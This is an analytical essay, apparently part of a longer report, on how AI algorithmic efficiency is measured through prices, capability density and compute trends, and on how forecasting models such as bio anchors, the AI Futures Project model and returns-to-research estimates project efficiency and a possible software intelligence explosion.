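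*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that this kind of overtraining, together with distillation, can reduce inference compute tenfold in return for 10 to 100 times more training compute. If a model takes 10^24 FLOP to train and 10^14 per answer, and its smaller replacement takes 10^25 to train and 10^13 per answer, the replacement uses less total compute after 100 billion answers. If the replacement takes 10^26 to train, the break-even point rises to about 1.1 trillion answers.

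Neither version requires a new algorithm. Efficiency has risen tenfold when measured by inference but fallen by a factor of 10 or 100 when measured by training. The companies that host open-weight models don't pay for the training, so their prices reflect only the gain. Those prices are a good guide to the cost of inference, but they poorly reflect the efficiency of AI development as a whole.

### Prices per token and per task

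Epoch AI's price series, from 2025, applies the fixed-score method to prices per token instead of training compute, and shows a much faster fall than *The Price of Progress*. The price per token for a given score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and score, with a median of 50. The median was 200 for data from January 2024 onwards.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figure: they count the extra tokens that newer models use, they cover a later period, and they include far more models. The second reason doesn't fit Epoch AI's data, where prices fell faster in the later period. The extra tokens explain only part of the gap, because Epoch AI excluded reasoning models. When it compared token prices with the full cost of running a benchmark for six of its trends, the largest difference was between a 400-fold and a 200-fold fall per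 year.

The choice of score probably explains more. In *The Price of Progress*, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Pooling all the scores gives a moderate average, while Epoch AI set its thresholds at scores that were records when a model first reached them.

*The Plunging Price of Thought*, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, measures cost per question, which takes into account how many tokens a model uses. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that the cost of achieving a fixed score fell by a factor of about 13 a year across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. OpenAI's o3 cost $0.30 per question to score about 81 per cent on GPQA Diamond. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna achieved that score for $0.0004 per question.

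The price of a given capability falls more slowly as the capability ages. The Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the price falls 66 per cent a quarter when a model first reaches a score and 32 per cent a quarter two years later, or about 75-fold and 4.7-fold a year. Emberson and Roodman suggest, but did not test, that the first developer to reach a score can charge a premium until rivals catch up. If they are right, much of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins and should not count as efficiency.

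*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures how the price of AI has changed across the whole market, not just among the cheapest models. It estimates each model's capability from 64 benchmarks and then uses a regression to track the price per token at constant capability. That price fell by 40 per cent a year, or a factor of 1.7, from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. The prices of individual models fell by only 7 per cent a year. Developers seldom cut the price of an existing model by much, but they often release a better one at a similar price.

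This result also depends on how one converts benchmark scores into capability. Zhu flagged six benchmarks whose results suggested that models might have trained on the questions. Removing them hardly changed the ranking of the models (correlation 0.998), but it changed the distances between them. The estimated yearly fall shrank from 40–59 per cent to 29–32 per cent, with each range depending on how Zhu handled measurement error.

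For the price per completed task, Zhu's estimates do not even agree on the direction:

| Start of series (all end July 2026) | Method | Yearly change in price per task |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | One regression for the whole period | +36% |
| September 2025 | Rolling 7-month windows | +120% |
| March 2026 | Rolling 13-month windows | −38% |

All three intervals include zero. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis counted each model's tokens per task only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. Zhu claimed in the first version of the paper that the price per task had stopped falling, but has withdrawn that result. That result doesn't contradict the 13-fold fall, since the per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be the cheapest at some score.

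Better token counts would help, but a task doesn't take a fixed number of tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that token use in programming varied widely between problems, and even between attempts at the same problem. Using more tokens did not lead to a higher success rate.

### Capability per parameter

A group at Tsinghua University avoids prices altogether. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density by comparing its size with that of a reference model:

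density = parameters a reference model would need for the same performance ÷ actual parameters

A 4-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) reports that density doubled about every 3.3 months, based on a trend fitted to 29 open base models. More recent work cites a doubling time of about 3.5 months. At these rates, density grows about 12-fold or 11-fold a year, respectively.

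The trend appears to hold for reasoning but not for knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual recall in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If density had doubled every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size should have gained about 15 percentage points a year. They gained about 1.6 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. A small model can apparently learn to reason like an older large one, but it can still store fewer facts.

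Density also differs from inference efficiency. It doesn't account for how many tokens a model writes, and it rises when a developer trains a small model for longer. In a mixture-of-experts model, the total number of parameters doesn't determine the operations per token.

### What each series can forecast

The price per task at a fixed score is the best guide to the future cost of something AI can already do, provided the forecaster allows for the age of the capability. If the price fell 13-fold a year, it would fall 169-fold over two years. For a capability that is already two years old, the price would fall only 22-fold over the next two years, at the later rate of 32 per cent a quarter. Epoch AI's per-token rates of 50 or 200 times a year are less suitable because they leave out reasoning models and come from a period of unusually rapid decline.

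Someone forecasting how many copies of a model a fixed stock of chips could run needs the software factor alone. A factor of 3.2 a year compounds to 33 over three years, with a 90 per cent interval of about 4 to 310. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the annual factor is close to the rate of progress in pretraining and treats the two as agreeing. The similarity is weak support for the estimate, because overtraining raises inference efficiency but lowers training efficiency. Multiplying the two rates would also be a mistake, because both can include the same gain from a smaller, better-trained model.

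Zhu's index suits economists who want to adjust AI spending for quality, but it is a poor basis for projection. Half of the index's fall came in two months when cheap new models entered the market, and the main estimate shows no fall between January and July 2026. The density trend may help predict a phone-sized model's reasoning ability, but not how much knowledge it will contain.

None of these series predicts the cost of using the best model available. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Among the models with the best value on GPQA Diamond, holding the cost fixed roughly halved the rate of improvement, although the effect was smaller on the other two benchmarks. Redwood Research is more optimistic about longer tasks. When it limited spending to between a quarter and a thirty-second of what a human would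 cost, the length of task models could complete grew just as fast. The falling price of old capabilities therefore doesn't show that frontier capabilities will be cheap to use, but forecasters can't assume they will be expensive either.

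## How forecasting models project efficiency forward

A forecaster projecting training efficiency needs a starting rate and a rule for extending it. Published rates differ by more than a factor of ten. Most come from fixed-score comparisons or from scaling laws with a time trend. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead starts from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

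| Source | Stage | Method | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image models | Fixed score | 1.7× | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image models | Scaling law with time trend | 2.5× | 1.8–6× (80%) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining | Scaling law with time trend | 2.8× | 1.5–64× (90 or 95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | Capability scale, model families | 6× | 2–50× (across families) |
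| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
| Scher | Mostly pretraining | Fixed score, adjusted by judgement | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining | Task length | 3.5× | 2–37× (95%) |
| Patel and Han | Pretraining, small runs | Experiment | 1.6× | 1.5–1.65× |
| Anthropic | Post-training | Informal guess | 3× | None given |

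Anson Ho, who collected many of these figures for Epoch AI, makes an overall guess of 10 times a year (80 per cent interval 2 to 50), but he is uneasy about what it implies. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, although the two models' algorithms don't look that different. At 3 times a year, the factor would be about 700. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, quotes a 2025 guess of about 4 times a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

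### A fixed rate in calendar time

The simplest rule keeps the rate constant. Ajeya Cotra used it in 2020 in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, which forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the necessary compute from biological comparisons, such as the amount of computation a human brain performs. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, this estimate assumed the model architectures of 2020, so later progress had to enter as a reduction. In simplified notation:

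log₁₀ C(t) = log₁₀ C(2020) − 0.30 × (t − 2020)/h

C(t) is the compute needed in year t, h is the halving time in years, and 0.30 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. The forecast date is the year the largest affordable training run reaches C(t). Cotra set h at 2 to 3 years and capped the total reduction at 1 to 5 orders of magnitude, with higher caps for harder versions of the problem.

Cotra's main source for h was Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months for image recognition. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes her reasons for lengthening it. She argued that researchers could optimise directly for a benchmark like ImageNet but not yet for a transformative task, and that such a task might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She added that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the other three main components of her model.

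The single number h therefore stands for all the steady progress that hardware and spending don't explain. Cotra considered the chance of a breakthrough separately.

Astral Codex Ten uses a scorecard by John Crox to compare Cotra's inputs with later data. Her assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, with algorithms contributing a factor of about 1.3. The later estimates are 10.7 for effective compute and 3.0 for algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithmic factor accounts for about 77 per cent of the shortfall. Her source, Hernandez and Brown, would have given a factor of 1.7, so roughly 30 per cent of the error in the algorithmic factor came from her adjustment and the rest from their figure.

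Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that the source used an easy target, AlexNet's accuracy. This can only be part of the explanation, because Erdil and Besiroglu later found a halving time of 7.7 months, about half of Hernandez and Brown's, at a similarly easy level of accuracy.

Cotra's halving time of 2 to 3 years now looks too long on almost any reading of the language-model data. Even the slow end of Ho and colleagues' interval is shorter, at 22 months. Byrnes, however, guesses that new learning algorithms, without better data or the switch to Transformers, improve efficiency by a factor of 1.3 a year, which is within Cotra's range. She may have been close on algorithms alone, but her model needed a rate that covered everything except compute.

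Her caps matter more at the faster rate. If efficiency triples each year, it improves by almost 3 orders of magnitude in six years, which is more than the total improvement her lowest cap allowed.

Another model of this type, Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, starts from Erdil and Besiroglu's rate for image models, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. It multiplies that rate by a "domain transfer" factor to account for the difference between image recognition and transformative AI. The modellers took the factor's values from an internal poll, so the model uses a range of possible rates. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, thought Cotra should have done the same, and called her model overconfident because it used a fixed value for algorithmic efficiency.

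### Adding orders of magnitude

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecasts capability by adding up orders of magnitude:

progress = orders of magnitude of compute + orders of magnitude of algorithmic efficiency + "unhobbling"

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* projects that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency will each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, which together multiplies effective compute by about 10 each year. Its third term, "unhobbling", covers changes that let a model make better use of its existing abilities, such as instruction tuning, step-by-step reasoning, tools, and the move from chatbots to agents.

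The first two terms are already in the same unit, but unhobbling is hard to convert. Instruction tuning, for example, added about 3.6 orders of magnitude on tests of following instructions and nothing on many others. The sum has no total unless the forecaster gives unhobbling a number, which requires choosing which tests count. Anthropic's older estimate of 35 times a year did include a number for post-training. In orders of magnitude, the estimate is the sum of 0.62 for compute, 0.45 for algorithms and 0.48 for post-training. Anthropic never explained the post-training factor, which makes up nearly a third of the total.

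In *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, combines the evidence into one software rate of about 4 times a year instead of adding a separate third term. He gives only a little weight to a rough estimate that gains from post-training techniques had reached a combined 10 times a year. He then raises the software rate to 6.3 because some improvements help more at larger scale, which adds a third to its logarithm (4^(4/3) is about 6.3). With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, software contributes 55 per cent of the progress.

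Lifland is highly uncertain about the size of this adjustment. It also complicates projection, because if part of the software rate comes from compute growth, that part should shrink when compute growth slows. He expects compute growth to fall from 4.5 to 1.55 times a year between 2028 and 2031, but the reason he gives for slower software progress is slower hiring of researchers.

### Efficiency as a product of research

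A third group of models makes efficiency depend on the work that goes into improving it. They use a law of motion from the economics of growth:

dS/dt = k × S^(1−β) × R^λ

S is software efficiency, R is research effort and k is a constant. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

growth rate of S = k × R^λ / S^β

When β is positive, the same effort produces slower growth as S rises, because researchers have already found the easier improvements. When λ is below 1, doubling the number of people working in parallel less than doubles the rate of discovery, partly because they duplicate each other's work. (This β has nothing to do with the exponent for data in a scaling law.)

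For S to grow at a constant rate, R^λ must grow exactly as fast as S^β. That gives:

growth rate of S = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. When effort grows steadily, each doubling of cumulative research multiplies efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

If AI systems do all the research and their effective number grows in proportion to S, then r = 1 is a threshold. Replacing R with S in the growth formula gives k × S^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, growth keeps accelerating without more compute, at least until software approaches some physical limit. Writers call this a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

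The law of motion also determines what happens if AI tools permanently double research effort. Suppose r is 1 and efficiency has been growing threefold a year. Growth speeds up at first, but improvements become harder to find sooner. Growth then returns to threefold a year, with efficiency about twice as high as it would otherwise have been, a lead of around 7.6 months. A fixed-trend model that doubled the speed of progress would instead project a ninefold gain every year.

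### Estimating r

The steady-growth equation also provides a way to estimate r:

r = growth of log efficiency ÷ growth of log research effort

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes this comparison using efficiency data from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measures effort by the number of human researchers. It finds that software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which puts r above 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, a range that allows for either an explosion or a fizzle.

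The numerator of this ratio is the residual, so any error in the efficiency rate changes r. The denominator is just as open to dispute, so the next table varies what counts as effort and holds the efficiency gain at threefold per year. Whitfill and colleagues cite a figure of about 1.6-fold a year for the growth of OpenAI's staff, and we can use 4.5 for the growth of compute.

| Measure of research effort | r |
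|---|---|
| Staff only | 2.3 |
| Staff (weight 0.67) and compute (weight 0.33) | 1.4 |
| Compute only | 0.7 |

The weights in the middle row come from an estimate for OpenAI by Ho and Whitfill, whose own value of r is 0.95. Counting only staff as an input attributes to them the results of experiments that more chips made possible. A software intelligence explosion would have to happen without more chips, so with these weights only the part of the return that comes from labour is relevant. At an r of 0.95, that part is 0.67 × 0.95, or about 0.64, well below the threshold.

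### Automation in the takeoff models

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model and Epoch AI's GATE add automation to the law of motion. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), both use biological comparisons, as Cotra does, to estimate the compute needed for AGI (roughly, AI that can do almost everything people can). They divide AI research into many tasks and assume how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20 per cent of them to automating all of them. The share of tasks automated, compute for experiments and compute for running AI workers together determine research effort. The law of motion turns that effort into software efficiency, and the resulting growth in effective compute automates further tasks.

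Davidson's model predicted AGI in about 2040 under his original settings. Compute and efficiency then grew faster than he had assumed, and updated inputs give dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

None of these models breaks the historical residual down into its sources. They fit the returns to research to a measured efficiency trend, so they treat the whole trend as the product of researchers' work. That assumption fits better data reasonably well if researchers made the data, but it does not fit progress that came from training the same methods at larger scale.

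### From task horizons to effective compute

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, keeps the law of motion but drops the biological comparisons. It estimates how much effective compute a future AI will need by using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. The first milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace all the human programmers at an AI company.

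The calculation works as follows:

1. Estimate how fast horizons and effective compute are growing now. Dividing one by the other gives the effective compute behind each doubling of the horizon.
2. Guess the horizon an Automated Coder would need.
3. Count the doublings that remain and add up the effective compute they require.
4. Simulate compute and research until effective compute reaches that total.

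For example, suppose the current horizon is two hours, the required horizon is one working year (2,000 hours), and the doubling time is four months. Effective compute grows by 1.45 orders of magnitude a year, as in Lifland's notes, so each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 0.48 orders of magnitude. Going from 2 to 2,000 hours takes ten doublings, or 4.8 orders of magnitude. If growth stays constant, this takes about 40 months.

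The AI Futures Project expects the horizon to grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If each doubling needed 10 per cent less effective compute than the one before, ten doublings would need only 3.1 orders of magnitude. The horizon would become infinite at 4.8 orders of magnitude, where the exponential version reaches one working year. The data so far aren't enough to tell which version is right. For Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, switching to a plain exponential in December 2025 delayed the projected Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

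This method doesn't need a separate unhobbling term, since anything that lengthens horizons counts towards effective compute. With constant growth, the starting efficiency rate doesn't change the 40 months. If it were 10 times a year instead of 6.3, each doubling of the horizon would correspond to more effective compute, but effective compute would also grow faster. The split between compute and efficiency affects the date only when compute, the number of researchers or automation departs from its past trend.

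To simulate such departures, the model sets research effort equal to research taste (skill in choosing and interpreting experiments) multiplied by experiment throughput, X:

X = (α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is compute for experiments and L is coding labour, both adjusted for diminishing returns. The median ρ is −0.155. Because ρ is negative, labour can't fully replace compute, so even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only by a finite factor. The forecasters' 90 per cent interval for that factor runs from 2 to about 200.

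Lifland's median settings put a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, in December 2031. The older AI 2027 model put it in January 2027 in the version where horizons grow faster than exponentially. About two years of this roughly five-year difference come from a smaller boost from early automation. In the older model, doubling research speed implicitly doubled the growth of efficiency permanently, a mistake that the law of motion corrects. Adding experiment compute explains about another year, and slower projected growth in compute and staff explains about one more. New parameter estimates explain the rest.

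The model has no separate term for data and assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. Lifland thinks modelling data properly would probably make the forecast dates a little later.

### The 2026 revisions

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the estimated doubling time for horizons from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, after horizons grew faster in early 2026 than the group had expected. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This cut was a judgement about what a horizon means and, unlike the new doubling time, does not reflect a measured trend. In the simple example above, Kokotajlo's two changes alone shorten the wait from 64 months to 40. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028,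 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. It extrapolates the growth of uplift minus 1, which is zero when AI provides no speed-up. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. With these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

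The current uplift is hard to measure. Surveys of Anthropic employees gave an average of 4, while Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. If the starting point were 1.04 and nothing else changed, the wait would be 44 months.

The other new method relates revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. The leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, so the forecasters guess how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in and use that trend to estimate the index score it would need. All three methods gave similar dates, which made the group more confident. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same three people chose the settings for every method, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift calculation before he set his own uplift parameters.

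The update also ties effective compute directly to the index. The model assumes that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and currently puts the index at 161, rising 15 points a year. The forecasters made the change partly because the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". In this version, the residual contains everything other than training compute that raises the index.

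Another correction accounts for AI's own contribution to research. The earlier code set efficiency growth at the rate human researchers would have achieved alone. If AI already speeds up research, effective compute is growing faster than the code implied, and each step in capability has needed more of it. The old calibration therefore predicted the Automated Coder too early. Even after this fix, Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought his results were too confident and lowered the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent. The group now makes its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible.

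### Efficiency driven by research compute

Whitfill and colleagues simplify the law of motion by assuming that compute for experiments is the only input that limits research. With S for software efficiency, C for training compute, E for experiment compute and Y for METR's horizon, they begin with two equations:

Y = F(S × C)

dS/dt = k × S^(1−β) × E^λ

The first means that the horizon depends only on effective compute, through some function F. Let ε be the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent, with methods unchanged. Then:

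growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of S)

The second equation leads to the same steady state as before, with growth of S equal to λ/β times growth of E. Because compute has been growing so quickly, they calculate that efficiency approaches this path with a half-life on the order of months. If training and experiments also take constant shares of total research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, and so:

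growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total research compute

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. If λ/β is also constant, ε must have been constant, which makes F a power law. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate halves the horizon's.

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether ε is constant by looking at the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in compute but share methods. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. On logarithmic scales, a single slope for both families explained 91 per cent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The figure rose to 95 per cent when they corrected for models trained with an inefficient split between parameters and data. Some flattening remained among the largest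 models, and the researchers don't regard the evidence as decisive.

Their estimate of ε is 0.454, which also yields the efficiency rate in the opening table. With a doubling time of seven months, the natural logarithm of the horizon grows by 1.19 a year. Dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62, which means effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. Dividing that by the annual growth factor of training compute leaves a factor of 3.5 for efficiency. If ε were 0.35, the efficiency factor would be almost 8.

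The forecast itself avoids this sensitivity because it uses only the ratio of past horizon growth to past compute growth, so the size of the residual doesn't affect it. But the forecast depends heavily on the assumption that compute caused the residual. Researcher numbers also grew during those years, so a model in which people drive efficiency could fit the same steady trends.

### Delays if compute slows

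Whitfill and colleagues apply the ratio to OpenAI's spending projections, as reported by *The Information*. Under these projections, compute keeps growing at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows. They assume that growth after 2030 continues at the 2029–2030 rate.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
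| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |

A slowdown delays more distant milestones longer because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after it begins. If the doubling time rose from 7 to 14 months in 2028, a milestone that was then two doublings away would arrive 14 months late, and a milestone four doublings away would arrive 28 months late.

They also tried a version in which ε falls as compute grows, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data might suggest. In that version, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model has a smaller effect. If staff growth is unchanged, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45 per cent under Ho and Whitfill's weights, instead of 50.

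Lifland's projected slowdown can serve to compare this method with the others. He expects compute growth to fall from 4.5 to 1.55 times a year, and growth in researchers from 50 to 10 per cent. Assume that efficiency was growing threefold a year beforehand, and that each model has had time to settle into its new steady rate:

| What drives efficiency | Efficiency gain per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Growth over five years |
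|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 3.0× | 4.7× | 2,200× |
| Human researchers | 1.3× | 2.0× | 32× |
| Research compute | 1.4× | 2.1× | 44× |

Aschenbrenner's sum behaves like the first row if the algorithmic term stays at its past rate. The bottom two rows are close only because Lifland expects growth in researchers and compute to slow by similar proportions. They would diverge if AI systems took over much of the research. In the law of motion used by Davidson and the AI Futures Project, AI labour could then make up for the shortfall in human researchers and raise efficiency growth again. Whitfill and colleagues' equation has no term for labour, so it rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption, as they acknowledge.

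## How a forecast changes with what the residual is made of

Calendar time, the number of human researchers and research compute fit the historical efficiency trend about equally well, because all three increased steadily while efficiency did. Economists call this an identification problem, because the data can't show which of them caused the trend. The three lead to different forecasts only when one of them changes pace.

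We can write the possible causes as one equation:

growth of log efficiency = a + b × growth of log compute + c × growth of log staff + d × growth of log data spending

The constant a is the annual progress that would occur even if no input grew, and b, c and d measure how strongly efficiency responds to each input. If every growth rate is constant, past data give only one equation for these four unknowns.

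Suppose compute grew by a factor of 5 each year and efficiency by a factor of 3, and ignore staff and data for now. In natural logarithms, 1.10 = a + 1.61b. This holds if a is 1.10 and b is 0, if a is 0.55 and b is 0.34, or if a is 0 and b is 0.68. Another decade of the same growth would make the estimate of 1.10 more precise, but it would not help us choose between these pairs.

The inputs have grown together, and Whitfill and colleagues think a slowdown in compute could well come with a slowdown in hiring, because the same investment pays for both. Better models also bring in revenue that pays for more chips, and Tom Cunningham and eight other economists include this feedback loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They cite estimates that staff at leading laboratories grows 2 to 3 times a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3 times. They found hardly any estimates of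 spending on data, so there is little evidence for estimating d.

Periods when the inputs diverge are more informative. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, described a year of progress with little growth in training compute, which counts against the idea that efficiency depends only on larger training runs. But developers were also spending billions on data, so that year doesn't show what drove the progress instead.

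### A slowdown in compute

Now suppose that compute growth falls from 5 to 2 times a year for four years. Training compute then rises 2^4, or 16-fold, whatever the residual is made of. The efficiency gain depends on its cause:

- If efficiency follows the calendar, it keeps tripling and rises 3^4, or 81-fold.
- If efficiency follows compute, its log growth stays at ln 3/ln 5, or 0.68, of compute's. Each doubling of compute then raises efficiency by 2^0.68, or 1.6 times, which compounds to 6.6.
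- If half of its log growth follows each, the yearly gain is √3 × 2^0.34, or 2.19 times, which compounds to 23.
- If half came from data curation that is now exhausted and the rest follows the calendar, the yearly gain is √3, or 1.73 times, which compounds to 9.

The last column assumes that the slower growth continues until effective compute has risen about 1,300-fold.

| Cause of the efficiency trend | Effective compute after four years | Years to a 1,300-fold rise |
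|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 1,300× | 4.0 |
| Half calendar, half compute | 370× | 4.8 |
| Half calendar, half exhausted data curation | 144× | 5.8 |
| Compute | 106× | 6.1 |

If compute had kept growing fivefold, the calendar, compute and mixed versions would all have given the same 50,600-fold rise. After the slowdown they differ by up to a factor of 12, and a forecaster can't tell from the history alone which one to prefer.

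A higher past rate of efficiency growth widens the gap between the two forecasts. If efficiency had grown 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, effective compute would rise 160,000-fold under the calendar assumption and 845-fold under the compute assumption, a ratio of about 190.

"Follows compute" can also mean two things. More compute for experiments may help researchers discover better methods, or larger training runs may get more out of the methods they already have. A developer that stopped enlarging its models but kept expanding its experiments would lose only the gains that come from larger runs.

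The distinction matters for limits on training. In its note on scale dependence, Forethought discusses a proposed treaty that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the cap after four years would match a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP using today's methods. If half of the log gain depended on ever larger runs, the cap would stop that half, and the figure would be 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Forethought concludes that a cap would hold for longer than its supporters expect and that banning algorithmic research would be less necessary. This conclusion is right if the gains depend on the size of the run, but developers could still look for better methods in many small experiments below the cap.

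The opposite policy, slowing algorithmic research while compute grows, looks harder on this view because scale-dependent methods become more obviously useful as training runs grow. Forethought imagines a world that never discovered the Transformer. Even a badly built Transformer might now beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, so researchers would be unlikely to miss it for long.

### Would automated research accelerate itself?

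Whether automated AI research would keep accelerating without more chips depends largely on whether the returns to research, r, exceed 1. Here r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, so r is ln 3/ln 3, or 1. Ho writes that replacing the threefold rate for efficiency with his best guess of 10 times a year should raise estimates of r several-fold. But if research effort is unchanged, r increases by a factor of ln 10/ln 3, or only about 2.1.

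He then gives a reason to lower r. The return to research in existing models includes gains that may have come from running the same methods at larger scale. If half of the log gain came from larger training runs, only the other half is a return to research, and r falls back to about 1.

The next table also shows labour's part of r, which is what matters when the stock of chips is fixed. The calculation starts from Ho and Whitfill's estimates for OpenAI, an r of 0.95 and a labour weight of 0.67, and assumes that those estimates are based on the threefold rate.

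| Past efficiency growth | r for all research inputs | Labour's part of r |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year, all from research | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 3× a year, half from larger training runs | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 10× a year, all from research | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10× a year, half from larger training runs | 1.0 | 0.67 |

A forecaster could reach almost any conclusion by choosing a row and a column. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The ranges include values both above and below 1, and Ho and Whitfill consider the available measures of research inputs and outputs very imperfect.

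Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more confident that r exceeds 1. In their 2025 report for Forethought, they estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months, or grows fourfold a year. This is a compromise between the eight-month doubling time for training and one of about four months based on the falling price of running models. Applied to a fourfold rate, Ho's correction would multiply r by 1.7 instead of 2.1. But prices also fall because chips get cheaper and margins shrink, so the fourfold rate may already be too high.

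Eth and Davidson acknowledge that compute could be a bottleneck, since a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and training each new model may take months. But they argue that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips could support more and more research.

That reply works best for methods that save the same share of compute at every scale. A method that helps only in very large runs doesn't reduce the compute that small experiments need. And if researchers have to test ideas on models close to the largest ones, and those models keep using all the compute available, greater efficiency may not allow more tests. Cunningham and colleagues say the main attempt to measure how well research labour can replace experiment compute was inconclusive, and that it is unclear whether larger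 models require larger experiments.

Ho suspects that large gains at constant compute are hard to find, since otherwise researchers would probably have found them. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation. Researchers may have developed methods that favour large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs. This explanation doesn't establish how many such methods exist, but it is plausible, and it means that even a perfect division of the past residual might not apply after a slowdown.

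Forethought's note on scale dependence gives reasons to expect both less and more from automated research on fixed chips. Progress at constant compute was slower than the headline trend, which is a reason to expect less. But each level of compute may make new methods worth finding, so an intelligence explosion that began when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP might have access to methods that are useless at 10^27. I find the first argument stronger because it rests on measurements, even if they are extrapolated, while the second mostly shows that the past may be a poor guide.

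Ho thinks better RL environments might raise capabilities without larger training runs, which would weaken the compute bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues expect the filtering of pretraining text to be a one-time gain, but they think AI systems could help design environments for post-training. So the part of the residual that came from data may include some gains that run out and others that automation speeds up.

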